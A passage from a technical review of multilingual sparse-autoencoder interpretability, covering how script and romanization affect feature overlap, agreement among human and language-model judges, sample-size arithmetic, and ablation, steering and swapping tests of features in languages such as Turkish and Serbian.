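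Their main results come from two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, but the pattern persisted in larger ones. The overlap between original and romanized text rose with model size, as the overlap between Serbian scripts did, but remained low, averaging about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B.

### Why the two results are compatible

The results differ mainly because the studies counted different features. Karne compared all the features active on a text, while Verma and colleagues compared only those that fire mostly in one language, which excludes features that fire on the same concept in many languages.

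Measured overlap can depend heavily on which features are compared. Suppose a Hindi sentence activates 20 features in Devanagari, its usual script, and 20 when romanized. Fifteen respond to the sentence's content and fire in both versions and in other languages. The other five in each version are tied to the script, with one set responding to Devanagari letters and the other to romanized Hindi spellings. Comparing all active features gives 15 shared out of 25 distinct features, an overlap of 0.6. SAE-LAPE would select only the five script-bound features in each version, giving an overlap of zero.

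A feature for mice or airports could also never meet SAE-LAPE's requirement of firing in nearly every text in some language. A plural feature might fire in enough texts, but if it worked across languages, its entropy would be too high for the method to select it. The results of Verma and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about whether concept features persist when the script changes. Their paper's title is broader than this evidence, although they accept in the text that some components are language-neutral and others script-specific.

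Serbian speakers write in the Latin alphabet every day, while romanization produced by software can look unlike anything people write. For example, software typically romanizes the Hindi word for "time" as *samaya*, but people writing Hindi in Latin letters usually write *samay*. Romanization can also erase distinctions between words, which doesn't happen when Serbian changes script. The Chinese words for "he", "she" and "it" have different characters but all become *tā*, so a gender feature could fire on the original but not on the romanized version, where the distinction is gone.

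Verma and colleagues considered whether their models simply failed to understand the romanized text. They had the models translate both versions into English and scored the translations by their similarity to a reference. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Language | Original script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.72 | 0.33 |
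| Japanese | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The model understood romanized Russian almost as well as the original, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the low overlap in Russian. It may explain much of the low overlap in Japanese. Verma and colleagues claim that the models understand romanized text but process it separately. The evidence supports this well for Russian, but less well for languages whose romanized form the models could barely translate.

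### Script in early and late layers

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied romanizations in everyday use, including Arabizi, the informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters. They gave Llama and Aya models the same sentences in native and Latin script and compared the average activation vectors. In deeper layers, the vectors for the two scripts became less similar and, in the Llama models, easier for a classifier to tell apart.

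They could also change the script of a model's answers, while largely preserving the meaning, by adding one direction to its activation vectors at each layer. This suggests that a model can represent script somewhat separately from content, so shared concept features and script-bound features could both be active on the same sentence. The direction seems to distinguish Latin from all other scripts. A direction built from Hindi and Arabic also turned Russian and Greek answers into Latin letters, and reversing it pushed Polish toward Cyrillic and Indonesian toward Thai.

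Gurgurov and colleagues studied whole activation vectors rather than SAE features, but the trend with depth matches the Serbian results. In Gemma-3-27B, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts stayed high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the output. The gap in miss rates also widened in deeper layers. Late layers prepare the next token, which has to be in one script or the other, so it makes sense for script to matter more there.

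The grammatical features in the 23-language study came from the middle layer of each model. At the middle of Gemma-3-27B, features missed Serbian Cyrillic only about 11% more often than Serbian Latin, so script alone is unlikely to be the main threat to those features. Language may be a larger threat, because features at the same layer missed about a fifth of the Serbian sentences in either script, even though they had fired on the same content in English and Russian.

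## How well human judges agree, and what they can read

Anyone who inspects a feature in Serbian, Turkish and Korean has to read the text and notice the right pattern in it. Several studies have tested how well people notice patterns, nearly always in English. There is much less evidence on how well they do this in languages they read poorly or not at all.

### Who has judged features

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested whether features from Gated SAEs are as easy to interpret as those from standard SAEs. Expert raters read each feature's activating examples, wrote an explanation if they could find one, and rated the feature's interpretability as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which SAE or layer a feature came from.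 The Gated features scored 0.13 higher than the standard ones on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

This design cannot measure agreement because no feature had more than one rater. The five Pythia raters each judged 30 features, which accounts for all 150. Researchers later repeated the design for JumpReLU SAEs, another variant. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, 405 features in all, again apparently with one rater per feature.

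Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) recruited the judges for *Sparse Feature Circuits* from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, though they describe them as crowdworkers. The judges rated interpretability from 0 to 100, giving randomly chosen features an average of 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. Features that influence subject-verb agreement averaged 62.3.

The judges also often labeled a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as "plural nouns". Readers who are not looking for grammar may therefore miss a plural feature.

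For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), two members of the team inspected 30 random features from each SAE. They used strict criteria, such as a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples and in weaker ones too. About 80% of the features from GPT-2 Small passed. But they warn that the raters may have been overconfident about features that really had several meanings, and may have missed hard-to-spot abstract features. For a layer where 24 of 30 features passed, they give a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 92%. That interval accounts for chance in which features they sampled, but not for mistakes by the raters.

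The table adds three studies that compared judges with each other or with a language model:

| Study | Judges | What they saw | Blind to | Language of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 5 and 7 experts | Activating examples | SAE and layer | Not stated |
| Marks and colleagues | Machine learning researchers | Examples and the effect of removing the feature | Not stated | Mostly English |
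| Kissane and colleagues | Two of the authors | Examples and effects on the output | Not stated | Mostly English |
| Jin and colleagues | Three people recruited at a university | Examples, then 15 new texts | Not stated | English |
| Paulo and Belrose | The authors | Sets of five passages | Activation range | Not stated |
| Liu and colleagues | Two of the authors | Explanations written by a language model | The system's scores and each other's ratings | Mostly English |

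Most of these judges were experts, and many were judging their own work, which can bias their judgments. Blinding limits this bias, as it did when raters checked the failed passages in the sensitivity study by Tian and colleagues.

### Two judges and forty features

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of agreement. Its system uses a language model to explain both what activates a feature and what text the feature makes more likely. A feature might activate on "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely". Two of the authors independently rated the explanations for 40 features, judging how plausible each explanation was and whether the input and output sides expressed the same concept, related concepts or unconnected ones.

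| Question | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation plausible enough to pass? | 37 of 40 | 0.83 |
| How are the two sides related? | 28 of 40 | 0.58 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which these figures put at about 57% on the first question and 29% on the second.

If a question has one right answer and two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 30% of features means the judges were wrong at least 15% of the time on average. Judges who agree can still both be wrong. These judges rated explanations that someone else had written, and two people who each wrote a label from scratch would probably agree less often.

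### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose avoided labels altogether with a test called intruder detection:

1. Choose a feature and one tenth of its activation range.
2. Draw four 32-token passages from that tenth, and highlight the tokens on which the feature fires.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one. Highlight random tokens in it, about as many as in the other passages.
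4. Ask the judge which of the five passages does not belong.
5. Repeat with new passages. The feature's score is the share of correct answers.

The authors looked for the intruder themselves for 56 features from a small language model, usually with 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. They found it 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations.

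Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. If a judge recognizes the intruder in a share *k* of the sets and guesses in the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{5} = 0.65$$

and *k* is about 56%. For the strongest activations, it is about 72%. The average also hides large differences between features. A third of them scored above 80%, while one in seven scored below 30%.

Two judges repeated the test on 40 features, with only three to five sets for each. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87, so they mostly found the same features easy and the same ones hard. They could still have seen different patterns, because a judge who thinks a feature stands for plural nouns and one who thinks it stands for words ending in *-s* could both pick the same intruder.

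The intruders were also fairly easy to spot, since a passage that activates an unrelated feature usually differs from the other four in many ways. Distinguishing "plural nouns" from "words ending in *-s*" would require an intruder that contains a highlighted verb such as "runs".

### Agreement, prediction and truth

Judges can agree with each other, and even predict well when a feature will fire, while giving it the wrong label.

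Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "voters", but not on plural nouns for things. Two judges read 20 examples from news reports and both write "plural nouns". They then receive 100 new words in context, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not, and use the label to predict which are which. All 50 activating words are plural nouns, so the judges get those right. Four of the random words are plurals such as "houses", and the judges get those wrong. With these invented numbers, the results are:

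| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges who wrote the same label | 2 of 2 |
| Predictions on which the judges agreed | 100 of 100 |
| Predictions that matched the feature | 96 of 100 |
| Plural nouns that activate the feature, in a list with 50 for people and 50 for things | 50 of 100 |

A third judge would not help, because the same 20 examples would probably suggest the same label.

To check GPT-5-mini, the language model that scored their labels, Jin and colleagues had three people describe 30 features and predict which of 15 new texts would activate each one. Each person made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of them matched GPT-5-mini's. This figure measures how often people agreed with the model, not how often they correctly predicted the features' behavior. GPT-5-mini's own predictions were right about 92% of the time in the main tests, so people could also have matched its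 mistakes.

Judges can agree on what a feature means and still be wrong if the examples they read leave out some of what activates it. Neuronpedia, the public feature directory, had 45 activating examples for feature 1830 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Most highlighted the English word "the", so two people reading them could easily have agreed on that meaning. Liu and colleagues tested the feature on nearly all of the model's 256,000 vocabulary tokens, one at a time, and it fired on 22. None of the 22 appeared in the stored examples. They included "inthe", the Italian *nel* and *nella* ("in the"), and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew.

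Even the better label, "Italian prepositional articles such as *nel* and *nella*", was incomplete, because the feature also responds to words in English and other languages. The label still got perfect scores on both of the system's checks. Every text written to fit it activated the feature, and no text written to fall just outside it did.

### One label for a hundred features

A label can also be correct without distinguishing the feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalyzed labels that experts had written for 722 features in the *Sparse Feature Circuits* project. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and had given the most common one, "plural nouns", to 101 features.

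These 101 features do not all behave alike. The experts noted that some fire in algebra or scientific writing and some in "multiple languages". For one feature, an expert wrote that it fires mainly on nouns in certain positions and added "not sure if spurious". Another 36 features are labelled "plural animate nouns", so some features do seem to respond only to certain kinds of plural.

McCann measured how much a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about seven features (2^2.85).

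The repetition comes partly from what the experts chose to study. Much of the project concerned subject-verb agreement, where plural features are bound to be common. Many of the 101 also come from different layers, and a model may carry the same information from one layer to the next.

If an English reader and a Turkish reader both label a feature "plural nouns", their agreement does not show that the feature does the same thing in both languages. It could fire on all plurals in one language and only on plurals for people in the other. McCann proposes a stricter test, in which a judge uses the label to tell text that activates the feature from text that activates only a similar feature. A judge given only the label "plural nouns" would have to guess between two plural features.

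### What a translation hides

Few people can read 23 languages, so someone who inspects a feature in all of them will mostly rely on translations or word-by-word glosses. Both leave out grammatical details, and a translation can add grammar that the original lacks.

The Turkish word *evlerimizde* means "in our houses". It consists of *ev* ("house"), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* ("our") and *-de* ("in"). If a feature fires on the part containing *-ler*, a reader who relies on the translation can't tell whether it responds to the plural or to houses, because "houses" covers both the noun and its ending.

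Because of grammatical agreement, Spanish marks the plural on the article, the noun and the adjective in *las casas blancas* ("the white houses"), while English marks it only on the noun. A feature that fires on *las* and *blancas* would appear in translation to fire on "the" and "white", which don't show number.

**Script.** The Serbian words *куће* and *kuće* have the same translation, but features often respond differently to the two scripts in later layers. Romanizing everything causes other problems. Arabic normally writes *kutub* ("books") and *kataba* ("he wrote") with the same three letters, so a romanized gloss shows the reader two different words that the model can tell apart only from context.

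Translation can add grammar that the original lacks. The Mandarin sentence *wǒ zuótiān zài jiā* means "I was at home yesterday", but the verb *zài* would be the same in a sentence about today. If a feature responds to words such as "yesterday", someone who reads only the translations could see a past-tense verb in every example and conclude that the feature responds to tense.

Linguists can avoid some of these problems with a more detailed gloss, which divides each word into parts and names their functions. *Evlerimizde* becomes "house-PLURAL-our-in". This shows where the plural is, but it also shows the word "PLURAL" to a reader who is trying to decide whether plurals are the pattern. The reader then depends on the categories chosen by whoever wrote the gloss.

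Native readers would be a better solution, but a search of recent preprints found no study in which native readers of several languages judged SAE features. The native speakers in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* checked paraphrases, not features. The study by Jin and colleagues may be the closest to a test of second-language reading, since its judges had high-school-level English, but it had no native speakers for comparison.

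### Language models as judges

A language model can read the original text in every language, so no translation is needed. It is also cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports a cost of about $45 to score labels for 540 features in 15 languages. Each feature was scored on two tests of 100 examples, for a total of 108,000 judgments at about 0.04 cents each.

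In English, language-model judges often find the same features interpretable as people do. On the intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores. There is less reason to think these judges are equally reliable in every language.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether models give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. It measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. GPT-4o was the most consistent, scoring 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. A model trained on multilingual data was not clearly better. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which a model's verdicts agreed very little with people's in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

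Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured consistency and accuracy on six sets of questions. Its basic judge was most consistent on MMLU-ProX, with a kappa of 0.55, but was right only 56% of the time. On XStoryCloze, its kappa was 0.24 and it was right 74% of the time. These figures show that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. They do not show that consistency lowers accuracy, because the two sets differ in difficulty.

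These studies tested how models judge answers to questions, not features, and some of the models are now old. Newer ones are probably better, but a model that reads activating examples still has the same limited evidence as a person. Its mistakes across 23 languages are also not independent, whereas those of 23 separate readers might be. Someone who cannot read Punjabi cannot directly check the model's verdicts on Punjabi examples. A native reader could check a random sample of the verdicts in each language, but the required sample size would have to be determined.

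### How many examples are enough

Suppose a share *q* of a feature's firings in one language are false, meaning that the concept is absent. The chance that *n* randomly chosen firings all look clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest *q* that clean examples leave open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 clean examples, *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. To rule out a rate of 5%, *n* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so a reader needs 59 clean examples.

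| Clean examples in each language | False-firing rate still possible | Judgments for one feature in 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 23 |
| 5 | 45% | 115 |
| 20 | 14% | 460 |
| 59 | 5% | 1,357 |
| 299 | 1% | 6,877 |

Making 1,357 judgments for a single feature would take more than 11 hours at half a minute each. The illustrations in the 23-language study show one example per language, although the authors presumably read many more.

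Three complications raise these numbers:

- If the reader finds one false firing, ruling out a rate of 5% takes 93 examples in that language instead of 59.
- The 95% confidence applies to each language separately. With 23 languages, there are 23 chances for a bad one to look clean. Keeping the total risk at 5% takes about 120 examples per language, or 2,760 in all.
- Readers make mistakes. If someone working from translations notices only half of the false firings, 20 apparently clean examples leave a rate of up to 28% possible.

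The calculation also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the feature's firings in that language. Top activating examples are not a random sample, and neither are 20 passages from the same document. Even if 1,000 top examples all fit the feature's supposed meaning, false firings could still be common among weaker activations.

Judges also can't tell how often a feature misses plural nouns by checking only where it fires, even if every firing is correct. To rule out a miss rate of 5%, researchers would need a separate random sample of at least 59 plural nouns in each language, and the feature would have to activate on all of them.

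For grammar, much of this work may not require new readers. Universal Dependencies already has labeled text in all 23 languages. Researchers could run a feature over that text and count its false firings and misses in each language, though the counts would depend on the annotators' definitions.

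## What interventions add to reading examples

A feature may fire on exactly the right words even if the model never uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by removing it while the model is running (ablation), raising its value (steering), or giving it the value it had in another language (swapping), and seeing whether the output changes.

### A "past tense" feature in English and Turkish

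Suppose a feature fires on English "came" and Turkish *geldi* ("came"), and readers have labeled it "past tense". The feature might actually respond to storytelling, which is mostly in the past tense, or, in Turkish, to the letters *-di*. Or the label might correctly describe when the feature fires, but the model might use something else to choose tenses.

Testing this requires sentences in which tense affects the next word. After "Ayşe came home and", a model should give "ate" a higher probability than "eats". After *Ayşe eve geldi ve yemek*, it should give *yedi* ("ate") a higher probability than *yiyor* ("is eating"). The present-tense versions begin "Ayşe comes home" and *Ayşe eve geliyor*. Suppose the feature's value is 5 on "came", 4 on *geldi* and 0 on both present-tense verbs.

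Ablation changes the English 5 or the Turkish 4 to 0. Steering changes a 0 to some chosen value, often a large one. Swapping uses only values that the model produced, for example by replacing the Turkish 4 with the English 5.

| Change | Outcome | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from "came" and *geldi* | "Ate" and *yedi* both become less likely | The model uses the feature to choose a tense in both languages |
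| | Only "ate" becomes less likely | The model uses it for tense in English but not in Turkish |
| | Nothing changes | The model does not use it here, or other features make up for the loss |
| Raise it on "comes" and *geliyor* | The next verbs switch to the past and little else changes | The feature can push the model toward the past tense in both languages |
| | The model starts telling a story | The feature may stand for storytelling |
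| Give *geldi* the value from "came" | The predictions barely change | The two values are interchangeable, provided that removing the feature has an effect |
| | The predictions change a lot | The feature's strength carries different information in each language |
| Give *geliyor* the value from "came" | *Yedi* becomes more likely | A past-tense signal from English also works in Turkish |

The proviso about removal matters because swapping the values of a feature that the model ignores would also change nothing.

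Any large change to an activation vector can disturb the output, so each test needs a control, such as removing an unrelated feature that fires about as strongly. It also helps to check what stayed the same. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changed tense and aspect using directions in the model's activations, and counted an output as successful only if it took on the new tense or aspect while keeping the verb's other properties and the sentence's meaning. Tense was easier to steer than aspect.

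### Removing features for single words

Features for a single word are the simplest to test by removal, because there is little doubt about what they stand for. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features among 3.9 million from six language models. They removed each one wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in the model's logit (raw score) for that word as the next token. For comparison, they removed other features of similar activation strength from the same SAE.

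Removing the single-word features lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the others in 178 of the 208 layers tested. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in one small model, Gemma-3-1B. Cho and colleagues had selected features whose directions resembled the vector for a word, and that resemblance alone might explain an effect on the word's score. But when they compared these features with others equally similar to a word's vector, the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

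Most of these effects are small, so "necessary" is a strong word for them. For features that stand for ordinary nouns, the score fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the word's odds by about 6% if nothing else changes. Only 13% of these features changed the score by more than 0.1. For features that stand for numbers, the score fell by 0.52 on average, which lowers the odds by about 41% under the same assumption.

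The model also often didn't need the feature. Cho and colleagues ranked all words by how strongly the layer's activation vector favored them, before and after removing the feature. With LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, the feature's word stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of features. With SAEs for the two Gemma-2 models, it did so for only 62% to 71%. Because both the language models and the SAEs differ, this comparison doesn't show which is responsible. But the choice of SAE mattered even within the same Gemma models. When the researchers matched 627 features from two kinds of SAE by word, removing the features from one kind disrupted later layers more.

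If removing the "past tense" feature has no effect, a researcher should try a second SAE or remove several related features together before concluding that the model does not use it. A positive result can also be misleading, because a feature for the single word "came" might pass a removal test on "Ayşe came home and". The test should therefore include many different verbs.

### Steering the language of the output

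Most studies that steer SAE features across languages look at the language of the output, which software can identify automatically. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, compared each feature's average value on 1,000 English sentences with its average on their translations. They then added the difference to a single feature while Gemma-2-9B continued 500 English prompts. The best features switched 98% of the outputs to Chinese, 94% to Japanese, 89% to Spanish and 85% to French.

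An instruction-tuned version of the model, told in English to use the target language, did so only 36% to 79% of the time, but its answers seem to have stayed closer in meaning to the prompts than the steered outputs did. Chou and colleagues scored similarity in meaning but gave a zero to any output in the wrong language. If the similarity scores and the language measurements come from the same outputs, those zeros can be removed by dividing the average score by the share of outputs in the right language. This gives about 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for prompting.

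Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, tested steering on a task with a known right answer. Three models had to translate English sentences, but the prompt did not name the target language, so the steered feature had to supply it. These are averages over the three models and five languages:

| Method | Outputs in the target language | BLEU |
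|---|---|---|
| Naming the language in the prompt | 97% | 32 |
| Steering with one SAE feature | 92% | 12 |
| Steering with language-specific neurons | 25% | 6 |

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Zwirner and colleagues found that the steered models mostly translated the sentences correctly but then wrote meaningless text, which lowered their scores. The 92% is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several features and reported the one that did best on this task.

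Steering did better when Llama 3.1 8B read English passages and had to answer questions about them in another language. Prompting produced answers in the right language 20% to 36% of the time, steering 38% to 82%, and the combination 84% to 96%. Answers in the right language were correct slightly less often with steering alone than with prompting alone.

SAE features are not necessarily the best way to steer a model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* reports a test in 32 languages whose score combined whether the output was in the right language and whether it was relevant. English prompts scored 67.7 out of 100. Adding the average difference between the activation vectors of two languages scored 84.5, and the SAE version of the same method scored 42.3. The survey warns that the test doesn't show whether the SAE's errors, its language coverage or something else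 caused the gap. *Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that training an SAE only on English makes language steering unreliable. For steering toward topics and other concepts, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) got much better results from SAEs than earlier work had, but prompting still did slightly better.

If raising the activation of a feature labeled "French" makes the model write in French, that supports the label, even if it is an inefficient way to get French text. Getting French text by prompting is little evidence about any feature, because it shows only that the model can write in French when asked.

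But a feature with a convincing label may have no such effect. Qian and Scherrer selected language features in Gemma-3-4B and checked them by hand against the text that activated them most. They then removed the features of one language, added those of another, or did both, at the last token of a translation prompt. When the target language was English, only 0% to 5% of outputs were in English, the same as without any intervention. When they instead replaced the whole activation vector with one from a prompt that led to English, 76% to 97% of outputs were in English. Using up to 100 features or making the change four times as strong still did not work.

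The hand-checked features may have had no effect partly because of where Qian and Scherrer intervened. They changed one token in one layer at a time, and the English switch happened near the middle of the network, whereas Chou and colleagues and Zwirner and colleagues got their best results from later layers. The features could therefore matter elsewhere in the model, but reading their examples was not enough to predict that they would have no effect here.

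### Swapping values between languages

Text in two languages can activate the same feature without the model using it the same way in both. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters wrote out solutions in each language. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages, and aligned the solutions by counting tokens back from the end.

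For each pair of languages, they found the set *S* of features active in both solutions. They replaced the values in one solution with those from the other, the donor. In the notation of the SAE equation, the new activation vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in S} \left(f_i^{\text{donor}} - f_i\right)\mathbf{v}_i$$

The bias, the SAE's error and all features outside *S* stay as they were. If the shared features are interchangeable, the model's predictions should barely change. Bogdanov and Huang measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They also recorded how often the most likely next token changed.

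The SAEs allowed 128 active features per token. Grouping the 78 tested layers by how many of these the languages shared gives the following averages for ordinary SAEs:

| Share of active features in common | Features swapped | Swaps that changed the most likely token | KL divergence per swapped feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 15 | 15% | 0.012 |
| 15% to 60% | 53 | 28% | 0.008 |
| Over 60% | 114 | 33% | 0.014 |

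In the last group, the languages shared 89% of their active features, yet swapping the values changed the model's top prediction about a third of the time, partly because each swap changed more features. But the effect per feature was no smaller than in the first group, so sharing more features did not make individual features more interchangeable.

Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of SAE, the Geometry-Invariant SAE, to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. Its training adds a penalty for each activation *i*:

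$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here *P*ᵢ contains the other activations from the same problem, and *s* measures how similar two sets of feature values are. The penalty falls as features become more similar within a problem than between problems. The penalty increased similarity between languages in nearly every layer, but it reduced the disruption per swapped feature in only 39 of the 78 layers. In Gemma-3-4B, disruption increased in all 16 layers. Higher overlap between languages is therefore not enough to show that features have the same function in each language.

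It is less clear that language caused the disruption. The researchers' same-language control swapped values between two identical runs of one solution, which cannot change anything. A better control would use two differently worded English solutions to the same problem. If swapping values between them also changed the next token a third of the time, the cause would be wording rather than language.

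The Gemma results, which make up nearly all of the last group, call for particular caution. Bogdanov and Huang trained their SAEs on rescaled activation vectors but did the main swaps with unscaled ones. When they repeated some tests with rescaled vectors, the results held for the Qwen models but changed for some layers of Llama and Phi. The Gemma layer they tried produced no valid swaps. In the main tests at that layer, swapping in values from a different math problem was no more disruptive than swapping in values from the same one, so the shared features may have carried little information about the problem.

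The most consistently shared features mainly marked the structure of a solution, such as the punctuation after a final answer. One Llama feature fired on German *ist* and Spanish *es* (both "is") where they introduced the answer. A reader who saw only those examples might label it "present tense of *be*". In Chinese, it fired on a colon in the same position, which suggests the feature marks the start of the answer.

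### Why a change in output does not settle meaning

Steering a feature for a cue can have the same effect as steering a feature for a concept. If a researcher raises a feature for the English word "yesterday" or the Turkish word *dün*, the model will probably write more past-tense verbs, as it would with a feature for past tense. Removing the feature can show which kind it is. "Ayşe came home and" contains no time word, so a feature for "yesterday" should be inactive there, and removing it should change nothing.

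Researchers also often push a feature beyond its natural range, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for grammar. Because feature directions are rarely perpendicular, this can strengthen other concepts too. If the "past tense" direction has a similarity of 0.2 with the storytelling direction, the feature adds 1 to storytelling at its natural value of 5. At 20, it adds 4, which might be enough to make the model begin a story. Swapping avoids extreme values, but it can still create combinations of values that never occur in real text.

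An intervention on features does not change the SAE's error term, which can be large. At the tokens that Qian and Scherrer studied, the error's length was 4% to 10% of the activation vector's length in Gemma-3-4B but 45% to 74% in Llama-3.1-8B. If much of the information about tense is in the error, the model can still choose the right tense after a researcher removes every tense feature.

The inputs that activate a feature can also differ from what it adds to the model's activity. Feature *i* fires when **e**ᵢ · **x** is large enough, where **e**ᵢ is its vector in the SAE's encoder, but it adds a different vector, its direction **v**ᵢ. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared **e**ᵢ with the vectors for input words and **v**ᵢ with the vectors for output words, without using any examples. They then checked whether each comparison picked out a group of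 related words.

In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features had related words on the input side, but almost none did on the output side. The input-side groups had nearly disappeared after the first third of the network, and by the last layer more than half of the features had related words on the output side. Other features seemed to influence which earlier tokens the next layer attended to. A feature that fires on past-tense verbs could therefore help a later layer attend to the verb, and raising its activation might not produce any past-tense words.

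Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined whether removing the same feature has a consistent effect. For each of up to 64 contexts, they recorded how the removal changed the scores of all possible next tokens. If Δ₁, …, Δₙ are these lists of changes, the average similarity between them is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

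A value near 1 means the removal always raises and lowers the same tokens. Hoang and colleagues tested three kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, using features selected because they help change which country the model names for a city. Of the 10,632 features with enough contexts, only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. That number depends on strict cutoffs, and more than half of the features fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined.

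A feature can be important even if its effect is inconsistent. In another task, the model had to find certain words in a list and give the label that earlier examples had paired with them. Removing nine features together, none of which had a consistent direction of effect, cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%. Accuracy averaged 94% after removing nine similar features chosen at random.

Removing a genuine past-tense feature might not affect the same tokens each time. It could lower the score of "barked" after "the dog" and the score of "ate" after "Ayşe", and in Turkish it would affect different words altogether. To test the feature fairly, researchers should compare the total probability of past-tense forms with that of present-tense forms.

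### An order for the checks

Since no single test covers all these errors, it makes sense to begin with the cheap ones and continue only if the label survives. For the "past tense" feature, the order could be:

1. Read random examples from the feature's full activation range, separately for English and Turkish. This catches labels that fit only the strongest examples, or only the language that dominates the top of the list.
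2. Run the feature on parallel sentences in past and present tense, and check the verbs. Because the two languages now share the same content, this catches patterns that come from differences in topic. It also reveals misses, such as a feature that fires on "came" but not on *geldi*.
3. Use minimal pairs to separate past tense from its likely cues. *Yedi* means "seven" as well as "ate", so a feature that fires on it in *yedi kedi* ("seven cats") is probably responding to spelling. "Yesterday's bread is stale" has a time word but no past tense, and "was sleeping" separates tense from completion.
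4. Show new examples to native readers of each language without telling them the proposed label. Mix in examples from unrelated features and from random directions. This catches patterns that readers see because they expect them, and grammar that a translation adds or hides. If readers also find "past tense" in many of the control sets, their agreement means little.
5. Remove the feature in both languages, raise it within its natural range, and swap its values between languages. Compare each result with the same change to a control feature, and repeat the tests with a second SAE. This catches features that the model doesn't use for tense, or uses differently in the two languages.

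If a feature passes the first four checks but fails the last, its label can still describe when it fires. But researchers would have no grounds for saying that the model uses the feature to produce the past tense.
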